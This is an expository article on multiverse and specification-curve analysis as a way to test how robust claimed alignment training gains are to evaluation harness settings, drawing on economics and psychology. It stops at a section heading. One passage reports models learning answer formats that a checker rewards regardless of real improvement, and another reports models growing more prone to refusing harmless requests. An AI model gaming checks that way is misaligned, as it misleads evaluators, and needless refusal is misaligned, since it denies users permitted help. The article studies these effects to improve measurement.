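# Multiverse analysis and the robustness of claimed alignment training gains

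## Training gains and the evaluation settings behind them

Multiverse analysis measures how much a result depends on choices that a researcher could reasonably have made differently. The researcher recomputes the result under every defensible combination of those choices and reports all the results instead of just one. The method comes from psychology and economics, but it also suits a claim AI developers often make, that a training step made a language model safer or more capable. Such a claim rests on test scores from before and after that step, and both scores depend on the test's setup.

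### What alignment training does

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using an enormous quantity of writing. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge but has no particular tendency to answer questions helpfully or refuse dangerous requests. Alignment training is the further training that instils those tendencies. Much of it also raises scores in mathematics, coding and reasoning, so the same methods serve both safety and capability.

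In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model examples of good responses and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make similar responses more likely. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that people (or another model) preferred and one that they rejected. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a second model to predict those preferences. The language model then generates new responses, and an algorithm updates its weights according to the second model's scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs themselves. The primer *Large Language Models* (2026) explains that DPO needs neither the second model nor the new responses.

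Reinforcement learning can also work without preference data. The model attempts a mathematics problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more frequent. Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, stresses that it can only reinforce attempts the model already makes. So a model may score higher after training because it solves more problems, or because an existing habit, such as a certain way of writing the final answer, has become more common.

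A training gain is the score after a training step minus the score before it, in percentage points. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of openly released Swiss models, gives scores after each stage. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 44.2 percent after supervised fine-tuning, 56.2 after reinforcement learning and 63.2 after direct preference optimization (DPO). The gain was therefore 12.0 points for reinforcement learning and 7.0 for DPO. Safety gains are calculated the same way. On BBQ, a test of social bias, DPO raised the same model's score from 68.1 to 80.5, a gain of 12.4 points.

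### One question on its way through a harness

Each of these scores is produced by an evaluation harness, the software and settings that put test items to a model, collect its responses and turn them into a score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, lists the decisions involved: which items to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its responses. A specification is one complete set of these decisions.

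One test item illustrates where an evaluation requires decisions. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) took it from ARC-Challenge, a collection of multiple-choice science questions. It asks for Anna's average speed over a 100-metre run, and the correct option is B, 5 metres per second. Lyu gave the question to the base model Qwen2.5-7B and to a model that another group had trained from it with reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics.

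The harness first puts the question into a prompt template, the fixed wording and layout around every item. Even simple tests have no standard template. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* compares four public code libraries that run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and each uses a different template. One includes an instruction to think step by step. Another adds that the last line must consist of the word "Answer" and a letter, and a third puts the question first and the instruction last. Lyu used two templates that differ by one sentence, a request to put the chosen letter in a box (a typesetting command that frames the final result).

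The harness may send a system prompt, an instruction that applies to the whole conversation, before the template. Two of the four libraries send none, one sends a prompt saying that the model is a helpful assistant, and the last varies the text by model. Evaluators can overlook this setting because some models come with a default system prompt. For three mathematics models in Lyu's experiments, the default includes an instruction to box the answer, so these models received that instruction even with the "plain" template.

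The next setting is the sampling temperature. A model produces its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. The harness always picks the most likely token at temperature zero and picks less likely ones more often as the temperature rises. The libraries in Epoch AI's comparison default to 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, and Lyu chose 0.

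The harness also needs a token limit, the maximum number of tokens the model may generate per response. Lyu set it at 2,048. A response that reaches the limit is truncated, so the harness never receives an answer that would have come in the last line. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, advises evaluators to publish the share of truncated responses next to every score, because a low score with heavy truncation reveals little about ability.

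Both models got Anna's question right. The base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The trained model ended with the letter B in a box. An answer extractor is a program that finds the final answer in each response so that it can be compared with the key. An extractor that looks only inside boxes finds nothing in the base model's response and marks it wrong. One that also accepts an answer stated in a sentence marks both right. Strict extractors are common, and Epoch AI has seen models score below random guessing on GPQA-Diamond only because they did not write the answer in the required form. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), from the team behind a widely used harness, warns that readers who have neither the extraction code nor the responses can hardly tell whether a score reflects correct answers or compliance with the format.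 Some harnesses avoid extraction by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A to D, but this requires choosing the exact position in the text at which to read those probabilities.

Safety tests rarely have an answer key that settles whether a reply to a question about fraud, for example, is harmful, so the harness usually passes the reply to a judge, a second language model with instructions to grade it. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, point out that using a judge combines many decisions: the judge model, the wording of its instructions, the rubric, the scale, and any worked examples. A numerical scale also needs a cut-off. The five benchmarks in their study all take their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies, but one counts a response as unsafe if it raises an ethical concern, and another only if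 it contains specific harmful details.

Last, the harness combines the marks into a score. With one attempt per item, as in Lyu's study, it takes the average. With several attempts per item, it can average them, take the majority answer, or give credit if any attempt succeeds. A model that is right one time in five will score much higher if any success counts than if the majority answer does.

### The gain under one specification

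Let *s* stand for a specification. The training gain under *s* is

*G(s) = score of the trained model under s − score of the base model under s*

where "base model" means the model as it stood just before the training step in question, even if it had already been through earlier steps. Writing the gain this way makes plain that there is one gain for each specification. Suppose three laboratories test the same two models on the same items, each with its own harness.

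| Harness | Base model | Trained model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| B | 55 | 65 | 10 |
| C | 68 | 71 | 3 |

Both models score five points lower on harness B than on harness A, perhaps because B's template is less clear. Statisticians call such a uniform shift a main effect, and it cancels out when one model's score is subtracted from the other's on the same harness. It distorts the gain only when the two scores come from different harnesses. For example, subtracting the 60 on A from the 65 on B would give a gain of 5 instead of 10.

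Harness C differs from A in another way. Its extractor recognises more of the base model's answers, so the base model goes up by eight points while the trained model, whose answers A could already read, goes up by one. The gain drops by seven. This is an interaction: the effect of the setting differs between the two models. In symbols, each score is the sum of an overall level, a term for the model, a term for the specification, and a term *c* for the particular pairing of the two. Subtraction removes the overall level and the specification's own term, which leaves

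*G(s) = (model term, trained − base) + (c for trained under s − c for base under s)*

Only the second bracket changes from one specification to the next. An evaluation setting can therefore shift every score on a leaderboard by ten points without changing a training gain. Another setting can eliminate the gain even though it barely changes the average score.

In Lyu's data, the measured gain from reinforcement learning on 500 ARC-Challenge questions is 30.6 points when the extractor accepts only boxed answers, and 9.8 points when it also accepts answers in sentences. Both extractors were applied to the same stored responses, so the models' behaviour can't explain the difference.

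The gain from training can also depend on settings that change the responses themselves. The Apertus models have a switch that makes them reason at length before they answer, and the MATH-500 gains above come from runs with it off. *Apertus 1.5* reports scores of 66.6, 66.4 and 74.0 after the three stages with the switch on. Turning it on reduces the gain from reinforcement learning from 12.0 points to −0.2, but barely changes the gain from DPO, which goes from 7.0 to 7.6. Explicit reasoning may already provide most of what reinforcement learning would otherwise have added on these problems.

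An evaluation setting's effect can differ greatly between models, so evaluators can't measure it once and subtract it everywhere. Verma scored the same multiple-choice test in two ways, using generated answers and letter probabilities, on three families of models. The gap between the two scores was 56 points for one model, 12.6 for the second and 1.6 for the third.

The smaller gain is not automatically the correct one. If a company feeds a model's output into software that reads only boxed answers, a model that has learned to use the box is more useful to it, and a gain of 30.6 points describes that improvement fairly. But the figure is misleading as evidence that the model has learned more science. Evaluators also disagree, with good reason, about how much to hold constant. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends identical scoring for all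 models but lets prompts and generation settings vary when the aim is to measure each model's best performance. A base model may score much higher with a prompt that suits it than with one written for its successor, which makes the gain smaller.

### Why training so often interacts with the settings

Alignment training changes how a model responds as much as what it says, and evaluation harnesses are sensitive to how a model responds. Interactions between training and evaluation settings therefore matter more than they would if training changed only what a model knows.

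Alignment training can change the length of a model's responses, so a token limit that was generous before a training step can be tight after it. In *Apertus 1.5*, reinforcement learning cut the 70-billion-parameter model's average response on three chat tests from 367 tokens to 253, and DPO then raised it to 495. *Apertus 1.5* also warns that the usual harness defaults, which were designed for base models, score aligned models too low because their answers run past the limit or the extractor misses them. This bias makes gains look too small, whereas the box-only extractor made them look too large, so evaluation settings can bias a published gain in either direction.

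Truncation is sometimes caused by the model rather than the evaluation harness. When the Apertus developers added written-out reasoning to the fine-tuning data, scores on two instruction-following tests fell by 12 to 14 points in reasoning mode, mostly because about a quarter of the reasoning texts became repetitive and never finished. Raising the limit above 32,768 tokens would probably not have helped these responses finish.

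Reinforcement learning rewards a response only if the checking program can find the answer, so the model learns to put its answer where the program can extract it, whether or not its mathematics improves. This formatting change then raises measured accuracy on an evaluation harness that extracts answers from the same place.

The wording of refusals can similarly affect safety test results. The Apertus models became markedly more cautious through the alignment stages and refused more and more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. A test made up only of harmful requests would record that shift only as an improvement. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite an experiment in which adding an apologetic opening, without changing the substance, shifted judges' preferences by up to 98 percent. Preference training could easily teach a model to apologise. A model that has learned to decline and then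 offer related, safer advice could pass under a judge that looks for specific harmful details and fail under one that counts any partial answer as unsafe.

### Sampling error is a separate problem

Scores also vary by chance, because a benchmark is a sample of possible questions and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error, the typical size of this chance variation, is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of 50 percent accuracy on 164 questions, for which the standard error is about 4 percentage points. Because a training gain is a difference between two models' scores on the same questions, researchers can estimate it more precisely by taking the difference on each question, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. If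 they also average several responses per question, the standard error of the difference on a 164-question test falls to 1 or 2 points.

Some apparent sensitivity to settings is only random variation. Epoch AI ran one model on GPQA-Diamond with various templates and temperatures and got averages from 74 to 80 percent. With 198 questions, the standard error of each run is about 3 points, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied by as much, so the spread is not evidence that the settings affected the scores. The 12.2-point fall in the reinforcement learning gain on MATH-500 is less likely to be noise, since its standard error is roughly 4.3 points even if the four Apertus scores are treated as independent.

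Adding test items reduces sampling error but does not remove an interaction between model and harness. Suppose the two models differ in correctness on a quarter of the items. Harness A, which shows a gain of 10 points, would then give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5.7 to 14.3 with 500 items and 9.6 to 10.4 with 50,000. With 50,000 items, harness C would give an equally narrow interval around 3. Each laboratory would have a precise estimate of the gain under its own specification, but further testing with the same harness would not reveal the disagreement.

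Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, puts this into a formula for the variance of a score. In simplified form it is

*variance = (variation between items)/N + (variation between prompt wordings)/V*

for *N* items and *V* wordings. An evaluator who uses a single wording has *V* = 1, and the second term stays where it is however large *N* becomes. The usual confidence interval leaves that term out. It therefore gets narrower as items accumulate, and in Messing's tests on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' responses, it contained the true value less and less often. In two further applications, to safety ratings and to political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent too small.

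These figures for scores and judgements do not carry over directly to gains, because any effect that a wording or a judge has equally on both models cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The error bar on a gain has to reflect how much the gain varies between specifications, which nobody can estimate from only one. Averaging over several wordings reduces the part of the error that comes from wording. For choices that evaluators make on purpose, such as the judge, the temperature or the scoring method, Messing recommends either averaging across the alternatives or reporting, next to the main estimate, how the result changes with them.

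## Multiverse analysis and specification curves in psychology and economics

Economists began computing results under many specifications decades before AI developers reported training gains. They usually use regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with one variable while holding other variables, called controls, constant. Theory seldom determines which controls to include, and the estimate can depend heavily on the choice. A regression with a particular list of controls is one specification, as is an evaluation with a particular prompt template, token limit and scoring rule.

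### Leamer's extreme bounds

Leamer (1983), in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, wrote that economists used this freedom to fit many models, perhaps thousands, and publish the one or few they liked best. Leamer thought the search was often well intentioned. But the textbook formula for a standard error assumes that the researcher fixed the model in advance, and readers can't tell from the error bar whether that assumption is true.

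Leamer split the uncertainty of an estimate into sampling uncertainty and misspecification uncertainty, which comes from possible errors in the model itself. More data do not reduce misspecification uncertainty, just as more test items do not reduce the prompt-wording term in Messing's formula. In Leamer's example, a room full of volunteers measure the width of a coin with rulers and get an average of 1.325 millimetres, with a standard error of 0.013. Adding three more rooms of volunteers would halve the standard error, but using a micrometer would be a better way to find the true width.

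Leamer wanted economists to publish how their conclusions changed with their assumptions, and not to believe any conclusion that a minor change could reverse. In extreme bounds analysis, the researcher divides the variables into important ones, which every regression includes, and doubtful ones, which a reasonable colleague might leave out. The researcher then calculates the lowest and highest estimates that any linear combination of the doubtful variables can produce. If both estimates have the same sign, the direction of the effect does not depend on how the researcher treats the doubtful variables.

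Leamer's worked example is the death penalty's effect on murder. A regression of 1950 murder rates in 44 US states, with all the controls included, gives an estimate of about 13 murders deterred per execution, with a standard error of 7. Leamer then imagined five researchers who disagree about what causes murder, and therefore about which variables are important.

| Researcher | Important variables | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
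|---|---|---|---|
| Right winger | Punishment | −22.56 | −0.86 |
| Rational maximizer | Punishment, economic | −15.91 | −10.24 |
| Eye for an eye | Probability of execution | −28.66 | 1.91 |
| Bleeding heart | Economic | −25.59 | 12.37 |
| Crime of passion | Economic, social | −17.32 | 4.10 |

The figures are changes in the number of murders per execution. The first two researchers find deterrence however they treat their doubtful variables. The "bleeding heart" can report anything from 26 murders prevented to 12 caused per execution. Leamer concluded that any inference about deterrence from these data was too fragile to believe.

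Other economists accepted Leamer's complaint more readily than his remedy. McAleer and Pagan, in *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics*, showed that the bounds are a function of the F-statistic for deleting the doubtful variables, a standard measure of how much worse the regression fits without them. In their view, the bounds therefore add nothing to traditional methods. They also objected that the method is arbitrary in a way exactly parallel to the selective reporting it was meant to replace. The table partly supports this objection, since the range depends on which variables the researcher calls doubtful. According to a summary in The Incidental Economist's *Leamer's EconTalk Interview*, Angrist and Pischke thought Leamer's complaint was correct, but not necessarily his remedy.

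### Four million growth regressions

In 1992 Levine and Renelt applied extreme bounds to economic growth. Researchers had by then linked dozens of variables to growth, each in regressions with its own controls. Levine and Renelt tested each variable alongside every combination of up to three others from a pool, and they allowed for sampling error as well. If regression *j* gives the estimate *b* with standard error *se*, the bounds are

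*lower = the smallest b(j) − 2 se(j), upper = the largest b(j) + 2 se(j)*

over all the regressions. A variable fails if the lower bound is negative and the upper bound positive. Almost everything failed, and some readers concluded that the whole literature had taught them nothing.

Sala-i-Martin (1997) argued in *I Just Ran Four Million Regressions* that the test was too strict. A variable fails if its estimate changes sign or becomes statistically insignificant (close enough to zero for chance to explain it) in even one regression, and anyone who runs enough regressions will find one where this happens. Sala-i-Martin kept three controls in every regression: income, life expectancy and primary school enrolment, all measured in 1960. Each of the remaining 59 variables was then tested alongside every possible set of three from the other 58, which took 30,856 regressions per variable and about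 1.8 million in total. A second round added the investment rate to the fixed controls.

Of the 59 variables, 58 failed the extreme bounds test. The one that passed was the share of the population that follows Confucianism, which is close to zero in most countries and so mainly picks out the fast-growing economies of East Asia. Even a country's income in 1960 failed when Sala-i-Martin tested it the same way, although it was significant in all but 7 of 32,509 regressions.

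Sala-i-Martin's alternative uses the whole distribution of estimates. Each regression implies a probability that the true effect lies above zero. The method averages these probabilities, giving more weight to regressions that fit the data better:

*probability above zero = sum over j of w(j) × P(effect > 0 in regression j)*

where the weights *w* add up to one and are proportional to each regression's likelihood, a measure of fit. A variable passes if at least 95 percent of the averaged probability lies on one side of zero. By this standard 21 of the 59 variables passed.

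| Variable | Regressions in which it is significant | Extreme bounds | Probability on one side of zero, weighted | Same, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confucian share | 100% | 0.0038 to 0.1266 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Equipment investment | 99.97% | −0.0396 to 0.5268 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Revolutions and coups | 2.81% | −0.0377 to 0.0358 | 0.995 | 0.696 |
| Land area | 0.02% | −0.0031 to 0.0043 | 0.532 | 0.539 |

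The two methods give opposite results for equipment investment because they test different things. Extreme bounds analysis rejects a variable if its effect disappears under any specification, and about nine of 30,856 regressions were enough to reject equipment investment. Sala-i-Martin's average measures how much of the evidence supports an effect in the same direction. It separates equipment investment from land area, which extreme bounds analysis puts in the same class.

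The question that matters depends on the claim. A developer who says that training improved mathematical ability needs to show a gain under most reasonable settings, and one odd template that erases it matters little. For safety claims, the stricter test can be appropriate, because someone trying to misuse a model chooses the conditions and needs only one realistic setting where the safety gain vanishes.

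The row for revolutions and coups shows a weakness of the weighted average. The variable was significant in fewer than 3 percent of regressions, yet it passed easily because one regression or a small group fitted so much better than the rest that it received nearly all the weight. Sala-i-Martin warned that a good fit can be spurious, for instance when a control is itself a consequence of growth, and therefore reported unweighted averages too. Four of the 21 variables drop below 95 percent without the weights. *We Just Averaged over Two Trillion Cross-Country Growth Regressions* (Steel and Ley, 1999) used a Bayesian form of averaging and agreed that some variables matter for growth, but picked out a substantially different set. The way a large set of results is summarized can also change the answer.

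### False positives without cheating

False positives, which are findings of an effect that doesn't exist, led psychologists to the problem. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, which should limit false positives to 5 percent of tests where there is no real effect.

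In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn simulated experiments with no real effect to show how common choices in collecting and analyzing data, which they called researcher degrees of freedom, produce false positives. When researchers measured two related outcomes and could report either one or their average, they got a false positive 9.5 percent of the time. The rate was 7.7 percent when they added ten participants per group if the first test was not significant, 11.7 percent when they could adjust for participants' gender, and 12.6 percent when they could drop one of three experimental conditions. With all four combined, 60.7 percent of the simulated experiments produced a significant result.

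Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recalled that they had thought "False-Positive Psychology" was unlikely to be published. Their retrospective opens with a 2012 article that misread the paper, citing it as a reason to avoid a large sample because one could supposedly cause a false positive. A sample size fixed in advance keeps the false-positive rate at 5 percent, whether the sample is large or small. The rate rises when researchers test, look at the result and then decide whether to collect more data.

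Gelman and Loken pointed out in 2014 that multiple comparisons are a problem even for a researcher who ran a single analysis, because other choices "could well have occurred with different data" (quoted in Error Statistics' *For Statistical Transparency*, 2016). Suppose a psychologist expects a treatment to improve mood, notices that the younger participants seem to have improved, and tests only that group. If the older participants had improved instead, the psychologist would have tested them and found an equally good explanation. More than one pattern in the data could therefore have led to a significant result, even though the psychologist ran only one test. Gelman and Loken called this the garden of forking paths.

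The same can happen in an evaluation of a trained model. Developers have more reason to look for faults in the answer extractor, and fix them, when a score is disappointing than when it is what they expected. This biases the published gain upwards, even though each repair is justified.

### The fertility study in 210 versions

Steegen, Tuerlinckx, Gelman and Vanpaemel (2016) proposed multiverse analysis, in which researchers run all the reasonable analyses of a dataset instead of choosing one. They demonstrated it on a 2013 paper by Durante, Rae and Griskevicius, which reported that women's religious and political attitudes vary with the menstrual cycle. In their data, single women in the fertile phase were less religious than other single women and more likely to favour Barack Obama over Mitt Romney, while women in relationships showed the reverse pattern. The paper's first study had 275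 participants and covered religion. The second had 502, repeated the religion questions and added politics.

Before running a statistical test, the researchers had to turn dates and questionnaire answers into categories. Steegen and colleagues identified five choices in this step. Where possible, they took the alternatives from earlier papers by Durante and her collaborators, so that the original team would find it hard to call them unreasonable.

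- **Fertile days.** The original study counted cycle days 7 to 14 as high fertility and days 17 to 25 as low. Other papers supplied four more definitions, including one that counted days 9 to 17 as high and all the rest as low.
- **Next period.** A woman's cycle day depends on when her next period is due. Researchers can estimate that date from the gap between her last two periods, from the cycle length she reports, or (in the second study only) from her own prediction.
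- **Relationship status.** One possible answer was "dating or involved with only one partner". The original study counted these women as single, but they could also count as in a relationship, or researchers could leave them out.
- **Irregular cycles.** Researchers can keep everyone, or exclude women with unusually short or long cycles by either of two measures of cycle length.
- **Uncertain dates.** Researchers can keep or exclude women who were unsure when their periods had started.

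For the first study this gives 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. Sixty of them are inconsistent because they use a woman's reported cycle length for one purpose and her calculated length for another, which leaves 120 datasets. The second study has 270 combinations, and removing the inconsistent ones leaves 210 datasets. Steegen and colleagues then ran the original test for an interaction between fertility and relationship status on every dataset.

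| Outcome | Published p-value | Datasets | Share with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religiosity, first study | 0.012 | 120 | 6% |
| Religiosity, second study | 0.004 | 210 | 42% |
| Fiscal attitudes | not significant | 210 | 8% |
| Social attitudes | 0.001 | 210 | 49% |
| Voting preference | 0.004 | 210 | 46% |
| Donation preference | 0.002 | 210 | 57% |

For religiosity in the first study, only 7 of the 120 datasets gave a significant result, including the one that produced the published p-value of 0.012. The p-values were spread almost evenly from 0 to 1, as they would be on average if there were no effect.

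The other published effects appeared in about half of their datasets. For social attitudes, the result depended mostly on how relationship status was defined. Nearly every dataset gave a significant effect when women who were dating or had one partner counted as single, and none did when these women counted as in a relationship. The definition of fertile days also mattered for religiosity in the second study. For voting and donations, Steegen and colleagues found no consistent pattern, and any of the five choices could change whether an effect was significant.

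They recommend using such results as a guide to better measurement. A clearer question about relationships would have removed one arbitrary choice and cut the multiverse to 40 datasets in the first study and 70 in the second. Hormone tests could replace guesses about fertile days. An evaluator can also shrink a multiverse by showing that an option is wrong, for example that an extractor misses answers any human reader would accept. *Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026), a guide for several disciplines, observes that the choices in a multiverse are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical rationale.

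Preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before they collect data, does not solve the problem. It stops them from choosing the analysis with the best result, but they still run only one and learn nothing about the others. Steegen and colleagues admit that their method is subjective, since someone has to decide which options are reasonable, but they consider it much more misleading to present one combination of options as if it were the only one.

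A share such as 42 or 57 percent is hard to interpret because all 210 datasets come from the same 502 women, so their results tend to rise and fall together. If the sample happened to include some unusually secular single women in the fertile phase, that alone could produce a significant effect in half the datasets, even if no real effect exists. Steegen and colleagues suggest the average p-value as a first summary but set no threshold for calling an effect robust.

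### The specification curve

*Specification Curve Analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) added a formal test of the whole set of specifications. Researchers using the method list the specifications, plot the results, and then test them jointly. The first two steps extend economists' existing habit of printing several regressions side by side in a table. A Harvard Business School guide to the method, also titled *Specification Curve Analysis*, describes the joint test as the new part.

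The main example is a 2014 paper that reported that hurricanes with more feminine names had killed more people, supposedly because the public took them less seriously. The same journal then published four critical letters, each arguing for a different analysis.

To list the specifications, the researcher writes down every decision between the hypothesis and the statistical test, the reasonable options for each decision, and all the combinations of those options. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015), an earlier version of the work, gives three conditions for including a specification. It must be consistent with the theory, the researcher must expect it to be statistically valid, and it must not duplicate another. For instance, adding 1 to a variable before taking its logarithm and adding 1.1 are both valid, but only one belongs in the set.

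One decision in the hurricane analysis was which storms to leave out. The original paper dropped Katrina (1,833 deaths) and Audrey (416 deaths). Simonsohn and colleagues considered six options, from keeping every storm to dropping those two and the three most damaging of the rest. They measured each name's femininity either by ratings on an 11-point scale or as male or female. Combining these choices with options for the controls, the type of regression and the exact form of the prediction gave 1,728 specifications.

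Simonsohn and colleagues also made exclusions that another team might not have made. They left out tropical storms, which also have names and cause deaths and would have more than doubled the sample, because few studies can expand their data so easily. Researchers often disagree about which specifications are equivalent enough to belong in one set. If two teams publish their lists of specifications, readers can at least see whether the teams disagree about what is valid or only happened to report different results from similar sets.

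The upper part of a specification curve plot shows the estimate from each specification, sorted from lowest to highest. Below each estimate, a column of dots marks the options that produced it. If the dots for one option cluster at the left or right end, that choice affects the result. For a training gain, each point on the curve would be one value of *G(s)*, and the dots would mark the template, token limit, extractor and other choices.

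Computing time is rarely an obstacle for regressions. Software described in *The Many Worlds of Analysis* estimates 1,000 specifications in seconds on a normal computer. If there are still too many specifications to estimate, Simonsohn and colleagues recommend a random sample of a few thousand.

In Simonsohn and colleagues' analysis, the hurricane estimates ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more for a feminine name. Most were positive, as the original paper predicted, but only 37 of the 1,728 were significant. About twenty specifications gave a negative estimate, and all of them needed an unusual combination of choices. The plot also made much of the argument in the letters unnecessary, because even with the original set of storms and the original treatment of damage, changing almost any other arbitrary choice made the effect insignificant.

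### Testing the whole curve

If there were no effect, about 5 percent of the 1,728 regressions, or 86, should be significant by chance on average, half of them in the predicted direction. The observed 37 is no more than that. But an average is not enough for a proper test, because the specifications share the same data and their results are correlated. In one sample chance might produce no significant results at all, and in another it might produce hundreds. No convenient formula describes this variation, so Simonsohn and colleagues measure it by shuffling:

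1. Shuffle the column of hurricane names and leave deaths, damage, year and everything else in place. Any connection between names and deaths in the new dataset is accidental.
2. Estimate all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data and record a statistic that summarises the curve.
3. Repeat this many times, which shows how the statistic varies when the null hypothesis of no effect is true.
4. Calculate the share of shuffled datasets in which the statistic is at least as extreme as in the real data. That share is the p-value for the whole curve.

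Two nearly identical specifications move together in the shuffled datasets as they do in the real one, so the test accounts for the overlap. Shuffling assumes that any hurricane could have received any name, which is plausible because the names came from lists drawn up in advance. When the variable of interest was not randomly assigned, the method uses bootstrapping, which draws new samples from the existing data and adjusts them so that the null hypothesis holds. To compare two versions of a language model, one would shuffle the labels "before training" and "after training".

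Simonsohn and colleagues propose three statistics to summarise the curve. The first is the median effect across all specifications, which does not account for how precise the estimates are. The second is the share of specifications with a significant effect in the predicted direction, or in the more common direction if there is no prediction. This share counts a result with a p-value of 0.049 but not one with a p-value of 0.051. The third is the average of the specifications' Z-values, which measure how many standard errors each estimate is from zero. Unlike the share, this average uses the strength of every result.

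A second example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 field experiment on hiring. They answered job advertisements with invented CVs of varying quality, under distinctively Black names or other names, and counted the calls from employers. Simonsohn and colleagues analysed the data with 90 specifications, combining three samples (everyone, men only, women only), 15 measures of CV quality and two types of regression.

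Of the three findings they tested, the lower call-back rate for Black names was robust, the claim that a better CV helps Black applicants less was weak, and the hurricane result was not robust at all. On the weak finding, Bertrand and Mullainathan had reported a significant benefit from better CVs for White names and no significant benefit for Black names, but had not tested whether the two benefits differed. That difference was not significant in either of the specifications in their paper. Similarly, when a training step produces a significant gain on one harness and an insignificant gain on another, the two gains may not differ by more than chance.

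The joint test can also work with some regressions whose assumptions the data violate. Simonsohn and colleagues simulated data with no real effect and analysed them with five such regressions. Each regression alone gave a false positive more than 40 percent of the time. Joint tests built from the same five kept the rate at 5 percent or just above, because the resampled datasets violate the assumptions in the same way as the original.

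### Teenagers, screens and potatoes

The best-known use of the method is a 2019 study of whether digital technology harms teenagers, in which Orben and Przybylski analysed three surveys with a total of 355,358 respondents. Such surveys allow an enormous number of specifications, because "technology use" could mean television, social media or any electronic device, "well-being" could mean the answer to any of dozens of questions, and the researcher can include or omit controls. In one survey, for example, they related television, electronic devices or the average of the two to loneliness and four questions about suicide.

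They found a negative association, but it explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being. For comparison, they calculated the association between well-being and regularly eating potatoes, which was nearly as negative. The study's conclusion rests on the median of each specification curve, so its reliability depends on how well the median summarizes the curve.

Semken and Rossell (2022), in *Specification Analysis for Technology Use and Teenager Well-Being*, argue that the median can be badly wrong. They accept the plot as a way to explore how results vary, and object to the joint test. Their first criticism is that the median gives every set of controls the same weight, including sets that omit something essential. They demonstrate it with simulated data:

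*outcome = b × treatment + control + noise, control = treatment + noise*

A regression that includes the control variable correctly estimates the treatment effect, *b*, while one that omits it gives *b* + 1, because the estimate then includes the control's effect. The median of the two estimates is *b* + 0.5. Semken and Rossell simulated 100 datasets of 1,000 observations each in which the treatment had no effect (*b* = 0). The average median was 0.498, and the joint test falsely found a significant effect in all 100 datasets.

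Shuffling doesn't help here because it breaks the treatment's connection to the control as well as to the outcome. The shuffled datasets are therefore free of the bias, and a median of 0.5 looks extraordinary compared with theirs.

Simonsohn and colleagues have a reasonable defence. Their rules allow only specifications that the researcher expects to be valid, and the simulation breaks them by including regressions that lack an essential control. But the rules are hard to follow with survey data, where nobody knows for certain which controls are essential, and Orben and Przybylski did include specifications with no controls. The objection is much weaker for experiments, because random assignment breaks the link between treatment and controls in advance. A training gain has similar protection if both models answer the same items under the same settings.

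Semken and Rossell's second criticism, that a median over different outcomes can hide effects in opposite directions, applies fully to training gains. In the teenage data, some associations differ sharply depending on whether parents or the teenagers themselves assessed well-being, and the median of the two can be close to zero. Similarly, an alignment step can make a model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often, as happened with the Apertus models. The median gain across a set of safety tests could then be near zero even though the model's behaviour changed a great deal.

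Their alternative, Bayesian specification curve analysis, estimates the effect separately for each combination of technology and outcome. Within each combination it averages over the possible sets of controls, with weights that depend on the data:

*weight of model s = exp(−EBIC(s)/2) / sum of exp(−EBIC/2) over all models*

EBIC, the extended Bayesian information criterion, is a score that is lower for models that fit better and higher for models with more variables. If one of two models has an EBIC 10 points lower than the other, it gets over 99 percent of the weight. In the simulation with no real effect, the weighted average was off by 0.001 instead of 0.498, and the method produced no false positives. To study thoughts of suicide in one of the surveys, Semken and Rossell averaged over all 1,024 combinations of ten possible controls.

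The method gave less reassuring results when applied to the same data as the 2019 study. Some technologies had associations with well-being that Semken and Rossell consider large enough to matter in practice, and these associations varied by device, gender and who assessed well-being. They do not claim that technology caused the differences in well-being, since unhappy teenagers may use screens more.

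The simulation favours their method because one of the two candidate models generated the data. In real surveys every candidate may be wrong, and Sala-i-Martin's warning that a model can fit well for the wrong reasons then applies to weights based on fit. Weighting by fit has a more basic problem with evaluation settings. An extractor that accepts only boxed answers and a more lenient one are not statistical models of the responses, so they have no likelihoods to compare. An evaluator who wants to give one of them more weight has to justify it by how people will use the model.

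## Many-analyst studies and the dispute over which analyses count

A multiverse analysis contains only the choices its designers thought of, and some of those may be choices nobody else would make. In a many-analyst study, the organisers give the same data and question to independent analysts and let each decide how to answer it. Because everyone has the same sample, the answers differ because of choices the analysts actually made, and sometimes their mistakes, rather than sampling error.

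### Twenty-nine teams and one question about red cards

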